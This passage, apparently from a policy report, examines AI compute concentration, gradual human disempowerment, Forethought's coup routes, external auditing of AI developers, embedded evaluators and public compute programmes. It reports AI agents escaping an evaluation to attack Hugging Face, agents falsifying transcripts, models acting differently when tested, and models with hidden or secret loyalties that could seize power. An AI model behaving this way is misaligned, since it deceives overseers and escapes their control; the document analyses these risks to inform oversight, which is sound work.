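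These steps would hold, and wages would move in the same way, whether a few companies owned the compute or every household owned an equal number of chips. But ownership would determine who receives the other 99% of income. With equal ownership, households would live on their chips' earnings, but if ownership stayed close to today's pattern, in which five companies own most of the world's AI compute, the money would go mainly to those companies' shareholders and lenders.

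The model describes where an economy might end up, but is much less useful for predicting when. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, call its predictions striking, but note that they concern a world with AGI and abundant computing resources. In 2026, chips were scarce and AI could not do all valuable work. Even so, Restrepo's result suggests that keeping their jobs may not be enough for people to keep their influence.

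### States and companies that no longer need people

Jobs give people influence as well as income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of economies, states and cultures even if no person or AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people because people vote, choose what to buy and go on strike and, at least as importantly, because people do the work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore mostly produce what workers want to buy. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate its citizens and avoid provoking them too much.

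AI then becomes better or cheaper at this work. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human analysts worries about a rival that has replaced them. Each decision to replace people may be sensible for whoever makes it, but workers lose income and bargaining power. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and police forces and armies need fewer people who might refuse an order.

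Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue. A government that does not need taxes can ignore its citizens and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison is suggestive, but oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when it finds oil probably matter a great deal.

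Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a democratic government taxed AI companies and sent everyone a monthly payment, people would rely on the state instead of the economy for support. Citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and it could threaten to stop the payments. A government that tried to protect its citizens from manipulative AI content would also gain more control over what they read. Companies might use their new wealth to influence policy, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

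In the milder version of this future, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the more extreme version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, even if each AI system follows its designers' intentions.

Most of this could happen even if compute were widely spread. If a million small firms owned a few chips each, every one of them could still save money by replacing staff. Spreading compute would help mainly because the government would have to tax millions of owners, who could organise and vote, instead of a handful of companies. But owning chips would replace only part of the leverage that people now have as workers, because a government could seize a data centre and, if it could still run the machines, get useful work from it without the owner's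 cooperation. It would get much less from engineers it imprisoned.

Past automation gives mixed support for the idea that machines make workers unnecessary. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, reviews studies of industrial robots. In the United States, areas more exposed to robots lost jobs and wages. German manufacturing also lost jobs, but growth in services kept total local employment from falling as much. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment as companies expanded their output. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may differ from earlier machines, which automated narrow tasks and left people free to move to other work, because AI may be able to do that other work too.

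That answer depends on continued technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption of such gradual accounts. If progress stalled while states still needed human soldiers, nurses and electricians, those people would keep much of their bargaining power. Slow adoption would have a similar effect while it lasted, and would give voters time to notice what they were losing. But the incentive to replace people would remain, so slow adoption would delay the outcome more than refute the argument.

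### Three routes to a coup

Forethought argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state without soldiers' support. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is well beyond the systems that existed when it published its report in April 2025.

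One route is singular loyalty, meaning AI systems that openly obey one leader. A president who commands the military has a legitimate reason to ask that military robots follow his orders. In an emergency, the army might deploy robots that obey both the law and the president without settling what they should do when the two conflict. If he then ordered them to surround the parliament, no human soldier would have to agree.

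A coup using military robots depends very little on who owns most of the world's compute. An army could buy robots from ten manufacturers that used ten different data centres, and one office could still command all the robots. Forethought proposes dividing command, for example by requiring several officials to approve large operations, so that no one person can direct enough robots to stage a coup.

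Hidden loyalties are a second route. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Years later, the army might buy robots designed by a descendant of the original model. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Forethought considers the deception basic and easy to detect. It also thinks that secretly building a loyalty into a prominent model would be hard today because too many people would be involved.

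Concentration matters much more here. If one developer were far ahead, outside auditors might not have AI good enough to detect what it had done, and the army might have no other supplier. With several developers of similar ability, one company's systems could inspect another's. But even a company with a modest share of the world's chips could corrupt its own models if AI had replaced the employees who would otherwise have noticed.

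The remaining route, exclusive access, depends on concentration almost by definition. A few people with much better AI than everyone else could hack an army's robots, design weapons in secret or plan a political campaign that no opponent could match. Forethought recommends sharing such abilities with legislators, auditors and others, but recognises that sharing a model is not enough if a few people keep most of the compute needed to get the best results from it. In the earlier example, a parliamentary committee with the same model as OpenAI but a thousandth of the chips would have 4,350 AI workers, while OpenAI would have 4.35 million.

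A group would not need to control everything to seize power. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. AI could also help a leader weaken a democracy gradually, for instance by providing enough cheap AI investigators to enforce minor laws against every opponent.

### Rivals, employees and the power switch

Competition between developers currently makes exclusive access hard to keep. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released their latest models within weeks of one another, and each had rivals with comparable AI. But Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise, and a company whose AI greatly speeds up its own research might get far ahead of the others. Competition also doesn't help against gradual disempowerment, because it is what pushes companies and states to replace people.

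Developers also still need their staff, who supervise even the research that AI leads. An executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model would have to hide it from engineers who could refuse, resign or talk to the press. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could do it today. That reason will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, and the coup scenarios begin after that has happened.

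A company would also have to overcome resistance from the state. A government can find a large data centre and cut off its electricity, and the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 with only a letter. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive responds to a threatened break-up of his company by building an army of small drones, which he can do only because he already owns a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. No AI developer has anything similar, and the authorities would have years to notice a company building it.

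State authority offers no such protection when the person attempting the coup runs the government. A court can declare his orders illegal, but it has no troops and depends on officials to enforce its rulings. Today, many officials would side with the court. If AI systems loyal to him had replaced most of those officials, a ruling might have no practical effect.

### A company, a government or an AI system

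These limits affect the possible controllers differently.

| In control | What it already has | What it would still need to seize a state |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Chips, early use of the best models, customers who depend on it | Armed force, and time before the state intervenes |
| Government | Police, an army, taxes, legal power over companies | AI that can replace officials and soldiers who might refuse |
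| AI system | Speed, many copies, whatever access its operator gives it | Chips that nobody can switch off, and armed force |

Of the groups that might use compute to stage a coup, a government seems the most dangerous because it already controls the army. It does not need to own the chips if it can give orders to the companies that do.

A company can gain considerable power over people without breaking any law. Marciniak calls this private governance. A provider's terms work much like rules, and customers can rarely negotiate them. Marciniak sees the greatest risk to people's rights where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody reviews them effectively. The vetted programmes for the strongest cyber models come close to meeting all four conditions. But Marciniak does not regard a company's size as a violation in itself, and European data-protection,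 competition and AI laws limit what companies may do.

If an AI system is in control, there may be no human winners. Kulveit and colleagues note that the debate often focuses on power passing to a small group of people, but argue that much of it could pass to AI systems instead, because they would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. This could happen without a rebellion. For example, a minister who approves every recommendation an AI system makes because she has no time to check them has already handed over most of her decisions.

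The same problem threatens anyone who hopes to rule through AI. A dictator who replaced his generals with agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could not be sure that they were carrying out his plan. Forethought warns that systems with hidden aims might help with a coup and then take power from the person who ordered it. This risk may discourage a careful plotter, but not one who wrongly believes his systems are loyal.

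### How worried are the experts?

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

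For each risk within their expertise, the experts estimated the harm over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a civilisational scale to something like democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, and again assuming practical, cost-effective precautions.

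"Power centralization" ranked fourth for average severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) each scored 3.49, so the order among the four means little. On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changed (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and 11% with precautions. For competitive dynamics, precautions lowered the estimate more, from about 17% to 7%.

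All the experts, whatever their speciality, also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources, including an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. An expert who feared a dictatorship and one who feared a few very rich companies would have rated the same item. A loss of $100 billion, twice what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026, would also count as catastrophic.

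The panel may have been more worried than experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, they rated the likelihood of harm only in their own fields, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often consider extreme outcomes more likely than forecasters with good track records do. They also found particularly wide disagreement about power centralization, which has no historical base rate. The survey is therefore better evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously than of how likely it is.

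The experts agreed that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. For most of the 24 risks, they assigned the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, who also have the most power to gain from centralization. One participant expected the problem to persist because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

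## Can outsiders check the leading developers without matching their compute?

A developer that secretly changed how its models behave would have more to fear if outsiders could find out. Outsiders can't match the compute of the largest companies, but most ways of checking a developer take far less compute than building a model. Permission to check is often harder to get than the compute.

### From reading documents to repeating the training

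*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and study its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers as the model runs. "Outside-the-box" access covers other material, such as training data, source code and logs. Outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get more.

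| Check | What the outsider needs from the developer | Compute the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Reports, policies and test records | Almost none |
| Querying the public model | An ordinary account | Little for short tests, a lot for long agent tasks |
| Testing without safeguards | A special version of the model | About the same as for the public model |
| Reading logs | Transcripts of what agents did | Little for a sample, a lot for a full search |
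| Inspecting weights | The weights, or supervised use of them | Enough chips to run the model |
| Repeating a training run | Data, code and settings | As much as the developer used |

Only the last of these requires compute on the developer's scale. At Nebius's October price, a team could rent eight H100s for six weeks for about $36,000 and run one copy of a frontier model continuously. Many universities could afford this, but the developers of the strongest models do not share the weights.

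Testing without safeguards also depends mainly on the developer's permission. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can plan a cyberattack learns little from a refusal, because a criminal might get around the refusal. The UK's AI Security Institute could test GPT-6 Astra without its usual safeguards on a simulated company network, but an ordinary customer with the same budget could not.

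Testing a finished model may be cheap, but it misses a good deal. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, developers use models internally long before they release them. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

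Very small teams can examine a company's procedures if the company gives them access. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and also found several.

Investigating why a model misbehaved can take much more compute. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to the news site The Decoder. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining the model without part of its training data to see how the result differs. Doing this at full scale would mean paying for another training run. Investigators could use a smaller model instead, but it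 might not misbehave in the same way.

An auditor may be able to check a developer's account of its own training by repeating a small part of it. If the developer saved the model at 1,000 points during training, the auditor could pick ten of the stretches between them at random and repeat only those, using about 1% of the original compute. If the developer had lied about 5% of the stretches, the auditor would have about a 40% chance of catching it. She would still need the data and the code, and she would have to allow for small differences between runs, since large clusters do not always reproduce a calculation exactly.

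### Why a proof is cheap to check

Finding the prime factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, takes 23 divisions if you try each prime number in turn, but checking them takes one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can be practically impossible, while a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant.

Formal proofs have the same advantage. In a language such as Lean, a fairly small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, no matter who found the proof or how much compute they used. Epoch AI's attempts to solve Erdős problems (questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős) with GPT-6 Astra used more than $220,000 of compute. If an attempt like that produces a formal proof, an ordinary computer can usually check it.

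Somebody still has to read the theorem and decide whether it covers the right properties. A proof that a program sorts a list correctly does not show that the program keeps the list private. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a theorem about billions of weights, so auditors have to rely on tests.

An auditor can refute a claim of safety with far fewer tests than she needs to confirm one. A single transcript may be enough to show that a model sometimes lies, but showing that it rarely does takes a great many tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n is 3/p. The auditor would therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. At $10 per agent test, that would cost $300,000.

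Even that might not be reassuring. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean more than 100,000 bad decisions that month. She also can't learn from the result whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### The rising cost of testing

Testing the newest models gets more expensive as they do longer tasks and reason for longer before answering. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. At those rates, a $1,000 set of tests would cost between $27,000 and $5.8 million three years later. The higher rate is very unlikely to last that long, but even the lower one would soon make testing too expensive for a small research group. Older models become cheaper to test, but that doesn't help outsiders check new ones.

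METR, one of the better-funded evaluators, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, which is about $71 million every 12 hours.

University researchers were worried about this gap in compute well before the current models appeared. In two studies that Marciniak cites, Ahmed and Wahed argued in 2020 that AI research was becoming less democratic, and Besiroglu and colleagues warned in 2024 that unequal access to compute threatened academic contributions to the field and independent scrutiny. Researchers without industrial-scale compute can still study smaller models and more efficient methods, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its best system.

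A university that rented 1,000 H100s for a year at the October 2026 index price of $2.74 per GPU-hour would pay about $24 million for about 0.06% of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Companies sometimes offer researchers free cloud computing, but Marciniak warns that dependence on a few providers can steer research towards topics that suit their platforms. He thinks universities need enough compute to test a company's claims without relying on that company, though they have no right to an unlimited amount.

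But more compute would solve only part of the problem. If OpenAI gave that university's researchers its training records, they could learn things that a rival with a million chips could not learn from the public model.

### Can compute make up for missing access?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether auditors with less access to a model can compensate with more queries or more compute. The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing jobs, and varied how much of the audited model each probe had access to, how many queries it received, and how large it was. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries, then access and queries could substitute for each other.

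The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a model approves 60% of loan applications from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. More queries and larger probes helped more than access to the model's internals, as basic statistics would suggest. If an auditor sends 50 applications from each group and approval rates are near 50%, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 10 points. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

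Access mattered much more in the second job, where the developer might be cheating. The probe had to tell whether the developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or its answer to some other input. Seeing the model's internals was decisive, and the early layers helped most, probably because they retain the most information about the input. Extra queries can't fully solve this problem if the developer can doctor every answer.

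The third job was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights). Access to one hidden layer provided most of the benefit, and more data and compute added modest gains. Access to more layers did not always help the probes detect kinds of lies they had not been trained on, but more compute still did.

These results don't show how much compute it would take to audit a frontier model, because the largest probes had only 200,000 parameters and the first two jobs used small models that Goyal and colleagues trained themselves. But they also cite an earlier exercise in which one team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. A secret loyalty, like those in Forethought's coup scenarios, would also be a hidden objective, so extra compute is a poor substitute for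 access to the weights and training data when auditors are looking for one.

### What outsiders got in 2026

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, had far better access than an ordinary customer, but on OpenAI's terms. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in their evidence. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI set the period they could examine and excluded its own response to the incident. They had seven agreed questions to answer and, as Goyal and colleagues point out, could not query the main model involved.

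OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

The investigators took no payment, but they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after an accident. They say this affected some of their decisions during editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Even an evaluator funded by donors can have a reason to go easy on a company if it wants to be invited back.

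In September, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Its other evaluators have less access, and some need its approval to publish.

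OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

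| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator may publish | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its findings, without approval but with narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves | Wider access, which Anthropic may grant after the first review |
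| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, after redactions | Confirmation of what staff say in conversation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A report after redactions, with no results from internal-only models | Any access beyond the agreed list |

OpenAI has not kept its promise of employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious restriction because an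 employee with bad news may not want OpenAI to know who shared it.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The current terms still have some value because they let outsiders learn where information is missing, though not what it is. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its staff said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

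Anthropic's better terms are still largely untried, and the real test will come when the embedded team finds something embarrassing to the company. METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report since the agreement, but its list of publications up to early November includes nothing labelled as the embedded team's work. Anthropic's redactions had already limited METR's report on the pace of the company's research.

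### Who pays the evaluators?

METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its assessments, and Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI. But both depend on the companies for compute. OpenAI will cover Transluce's compute and supply its devices, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in their investigation. An independent group without such help would have had to raise that money in a few weeks.

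Accenture, a large consulting firm, is in a much more awkward position. Anthropic named the firm its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

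Companies in other industries also choose and pay their auditors, and most audits are not corrupt. But the accounting firm Arthur Andersen sold consulting services to the energy company Enron while auditing it, and did not stop the fraud that destroyed both firms. Financial auditors at least work to common standards and answer to regulators, while evaluators of AI systems have no common standards or regulator to rely on if a developer narrows the terms of an evaluation or does not invite them back.

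### Who can force a developer to open up?

In the United States, most of this access is voluntary. Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September and agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of keeping that commitment. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments may well satisfy the accord, though they fall short of what the company's chief executive promised. The accord therefore seems to require less than the companies had already offered.

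Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With these powers, the Commission can examine much more than a customer can, without needing a frontier data centre. It needs staff who know which records to ask for, and METR already gives technical assistance to its AI Office.

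American states have not gone as far. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's models several times. California's SB 53 was meant to inform the public about accidents, and it requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". But Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known accident of the year, happened during an evaluation and did not trigger the duty to report, although the agents had left the test and broken into a real company.

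Governments can also use lawsuits and investigations to seek internal documents that no evaluator could demand. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, has opened an investigation of the industry. But lawsuits are slow and usually follow the harm, and much of the evidence may never become public.

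### Should auditors use the company's own AI?

An auditor with permission to read everything may still need AI to do it. The 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI supplied the credits and let them send requests unusually fast, so the agents presumably ran mostly on OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that these agents protected the ones they examined. But models from one developer may miss the same problems, and agents had already falsified parts of some transcripts.

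Refusing to use the developer's AI could make an audit worse. Its newest model may be the best available at finding subtle flaws in the developer's code, and an auditor can check a flaw once she knows where to look. She should be much more wary of a clean report from the same model, because it is harder to confirm that the code has no flaws.

A model from another developer would be less likely to overlook the same things, but sending it the transcripts could expose trade secrets to a competitor. An auditor could avoid this by running an open-weight model on isolated machines inside the company's building. That model might be weaker than the developer's best one, so she would do better to use both and read a sample of the transcripts herself.

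A company that supplies an evaluator's laptop could record every search she makes and learn what she suspects before she asks for the relevant files. But companies have good reason to keep their secrets on their own hardware. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models after a researcher's AI-written app failed to block strangers. In a second incident, attackers probed its systems, where some sensitive model outputs were accessible in principle, though METR believes nobody took them. A sensible division would keep weights and raw transcripts on the company's machines and let evaluators keep their notes and drafts on their own.

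Auditors can also test how well an AI reader works before they trust it. Suppose they plant 20 false entries in a set of transcripts and the reader finds 18, or 90%. If it also flags 45 real problems, and these were about as hard to find as the planted entries, there are probably about 50 in total, so the auditors should look for about five more. The estimate will be too low if agents have hidden some of their actions in a way the auditors did not think to imitate.

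## Which policies would change who has access and who is limited?

Most people who want to use, check or compete with frontier AI have far less compute than its developers. A government can buy chips for public use, encourage developers to release model weights, or make companies serve customers on fair terms. It can also limit what the largest users of compute do. These measures help different people, and some conflict with each other.

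### How much compute do governments provide?

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which lends computing time to researchers and teachers. In January 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed 1,360 chips of the H100 class and about 2,100 older Nvidia chips. NAIRR shares many of these machines with other users, so it has fewer chips to allocate than the list shows. Even all 1,360 newer chips would be only about 0.007% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

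Applicants for a research project write a proposal of under three pages, which at least two experts review. Successful applicants hear back within three months, and they must use the compute within a year and publish their results. They must work in the United States but usually don't have to be citizens.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If each took part for a year, about 360 were active at any one time, and dividing the newer chips equally would give each fewer than four. That is enough to teach a course or study a small model, but not to run the largest open-weight models.

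The committee that matches projects to machines includes a representative of every organisation that provides the machines. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic contribute model services, so a researcher who hopes to expose a fault in one of their models might not want them to read her plan. Dahan and colleagues explain that she can hide it from private partners only if she limits her request to government-funded resources.

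Private contributors can also withdraw. In January 2026, the cloud services contributed by Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause". According to NSF, another company, Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100 chips, enough to run 114 of them continuously for a year.

Public machines also wear out. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's computers were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. But 87.5% of this capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. Its closure would leave the equivalent of only about 600 H100s.

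Much of the new American money pays for organising access to compute. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre that will run NAIRR's website, training and support. The centre won't buy any computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF, which calls access to AI infrastructure "highly uneven", has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. It expects states, universities, companies and donors to pool resources to provide the compute.

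NSF does not expect to match the largest companies. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, a senior official at the agency, says NSF will be "priced out" of the very highest end. She wants researchers to have access one level down, close enough to the frontier that a promising idea can move up to it.

The European Union has spent more. Its supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU (2026), reported in January that 27,104 GH200 chips were "coming soon" at three sites. A GH200 combines an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. Most of the chips are in JUPITER, a German supercomputer that now ranks among the ten most powerful in the world.

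EuroHPC also runs 19 "AI Factories", which combine AI supercomputers with training and technical help. Small companies and start-ups can use them for free. Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency, describes a "Fast Lane" that offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours for up to three months. That is enough to run about 23 chips continuously for three months, and would cost about $137,000 at the October 2026 H100 index price. Projects that need more can apply for up to a year.

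Britain's AI Research Resource is built around Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GH200 chips. Researchers and smaller companies apply for time on it. India's government instead subsidises the rent on chips that private cloud companies own. By late 2025, the IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000 chips of several kinds, at an average price of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) an hour. One start-up, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 H100s for six months to build a model for Indian languages.

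| Programme | Chips | Share of 20 million H100-equivalents | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (United States) | 1,360 H100-class | 0.007% | Researchers and teachers |
| EuroHPC (Europe) | 27,104 GH200 | 0.14% | Researchers, companies, public bodies |
| AI Research Resource (Britain) | 5,448 GH200 | 0.03% | Researchers, smaller companies |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000, mixed | About 0.2% | Start-ups, researchers, government |

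The four programmes together have less than 0.4% of the world's compute, which is about 4% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. India's share is approximate because the table counts each of its chips as one H100.

A government that wanted 1% of the world's 2025 compute, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 79,000 GB200 chips, which would cost up to $4 billion before buildings and electricity. If the world's compute then grew 2.6-fold in a year, keeping that 1% share would require more than $6 billion of additional chips at the same prices. Britain has promised to expand its research compute twentyfold by 2030. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow nearly 120-fold in five years, and Britain would lose most of its share even if it kept its promise.

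### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission has more ambitious plans for up to seven "AI gigafactories". According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the gigafactories could receive up to €10 billion in public money and should attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027.

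Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion is committed so far. This matches the first phase, in which four projects can get up to €100 million each from the EU and three others up to €200 million each. A second phase could add €4 billion, and national governments would match the EU's contributions.

ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the four smaller projects must eventually have three times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI Factory, and the three larger ones at least four times as many. If the baseline is JUPITER, which has about 24,000 chips, the seven projects together would have at least 576,000. If each chip were as fast as a GB200, they would equal about 1.45 million H100s, somewhat less than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. This would be a huge increase for Europe, but the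 gigafactories will not start operating until around 2028, when OpenAI will presumably have far more.

Private partners would help own and run the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and national governments would buy computing time on them. Who benefits would therefore depend on how much time these public bodies buy and whom they give it to. The chips would be American (the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm), so European users would still depend on US export policy.

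During a shortage, a government that buys chips may outbid a small company for them. Public compute also gives officials a say in whose research goes ahead. A government could favour loyal universities or cut off a critic, although NAIRR's use of outside reviewers makes this harder. Public compute is still well suited to auditing and university research, where a few dozen chips can make a large difference, but it does very little to reduce the power of the companies with the most compute.

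### What can people do with an open-weight model?

Releasing a model's weights gives many more people access to strong AI, at little cost to the public. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

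For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI's range for Kimi is 148 to 159, so the lag of any single model is uncertain.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of three months, so the gap may have widened slightly since then. The latest estimate predates GPT-6 Astra. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

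The Kimi K2 models each have about a trillion weights. At four bits per weight, a model would take up 500 gigabytes, but the actual size is closer to 600 because developers store some parts more precisely. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, which leaves little room for the text the model is working on. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves much more.

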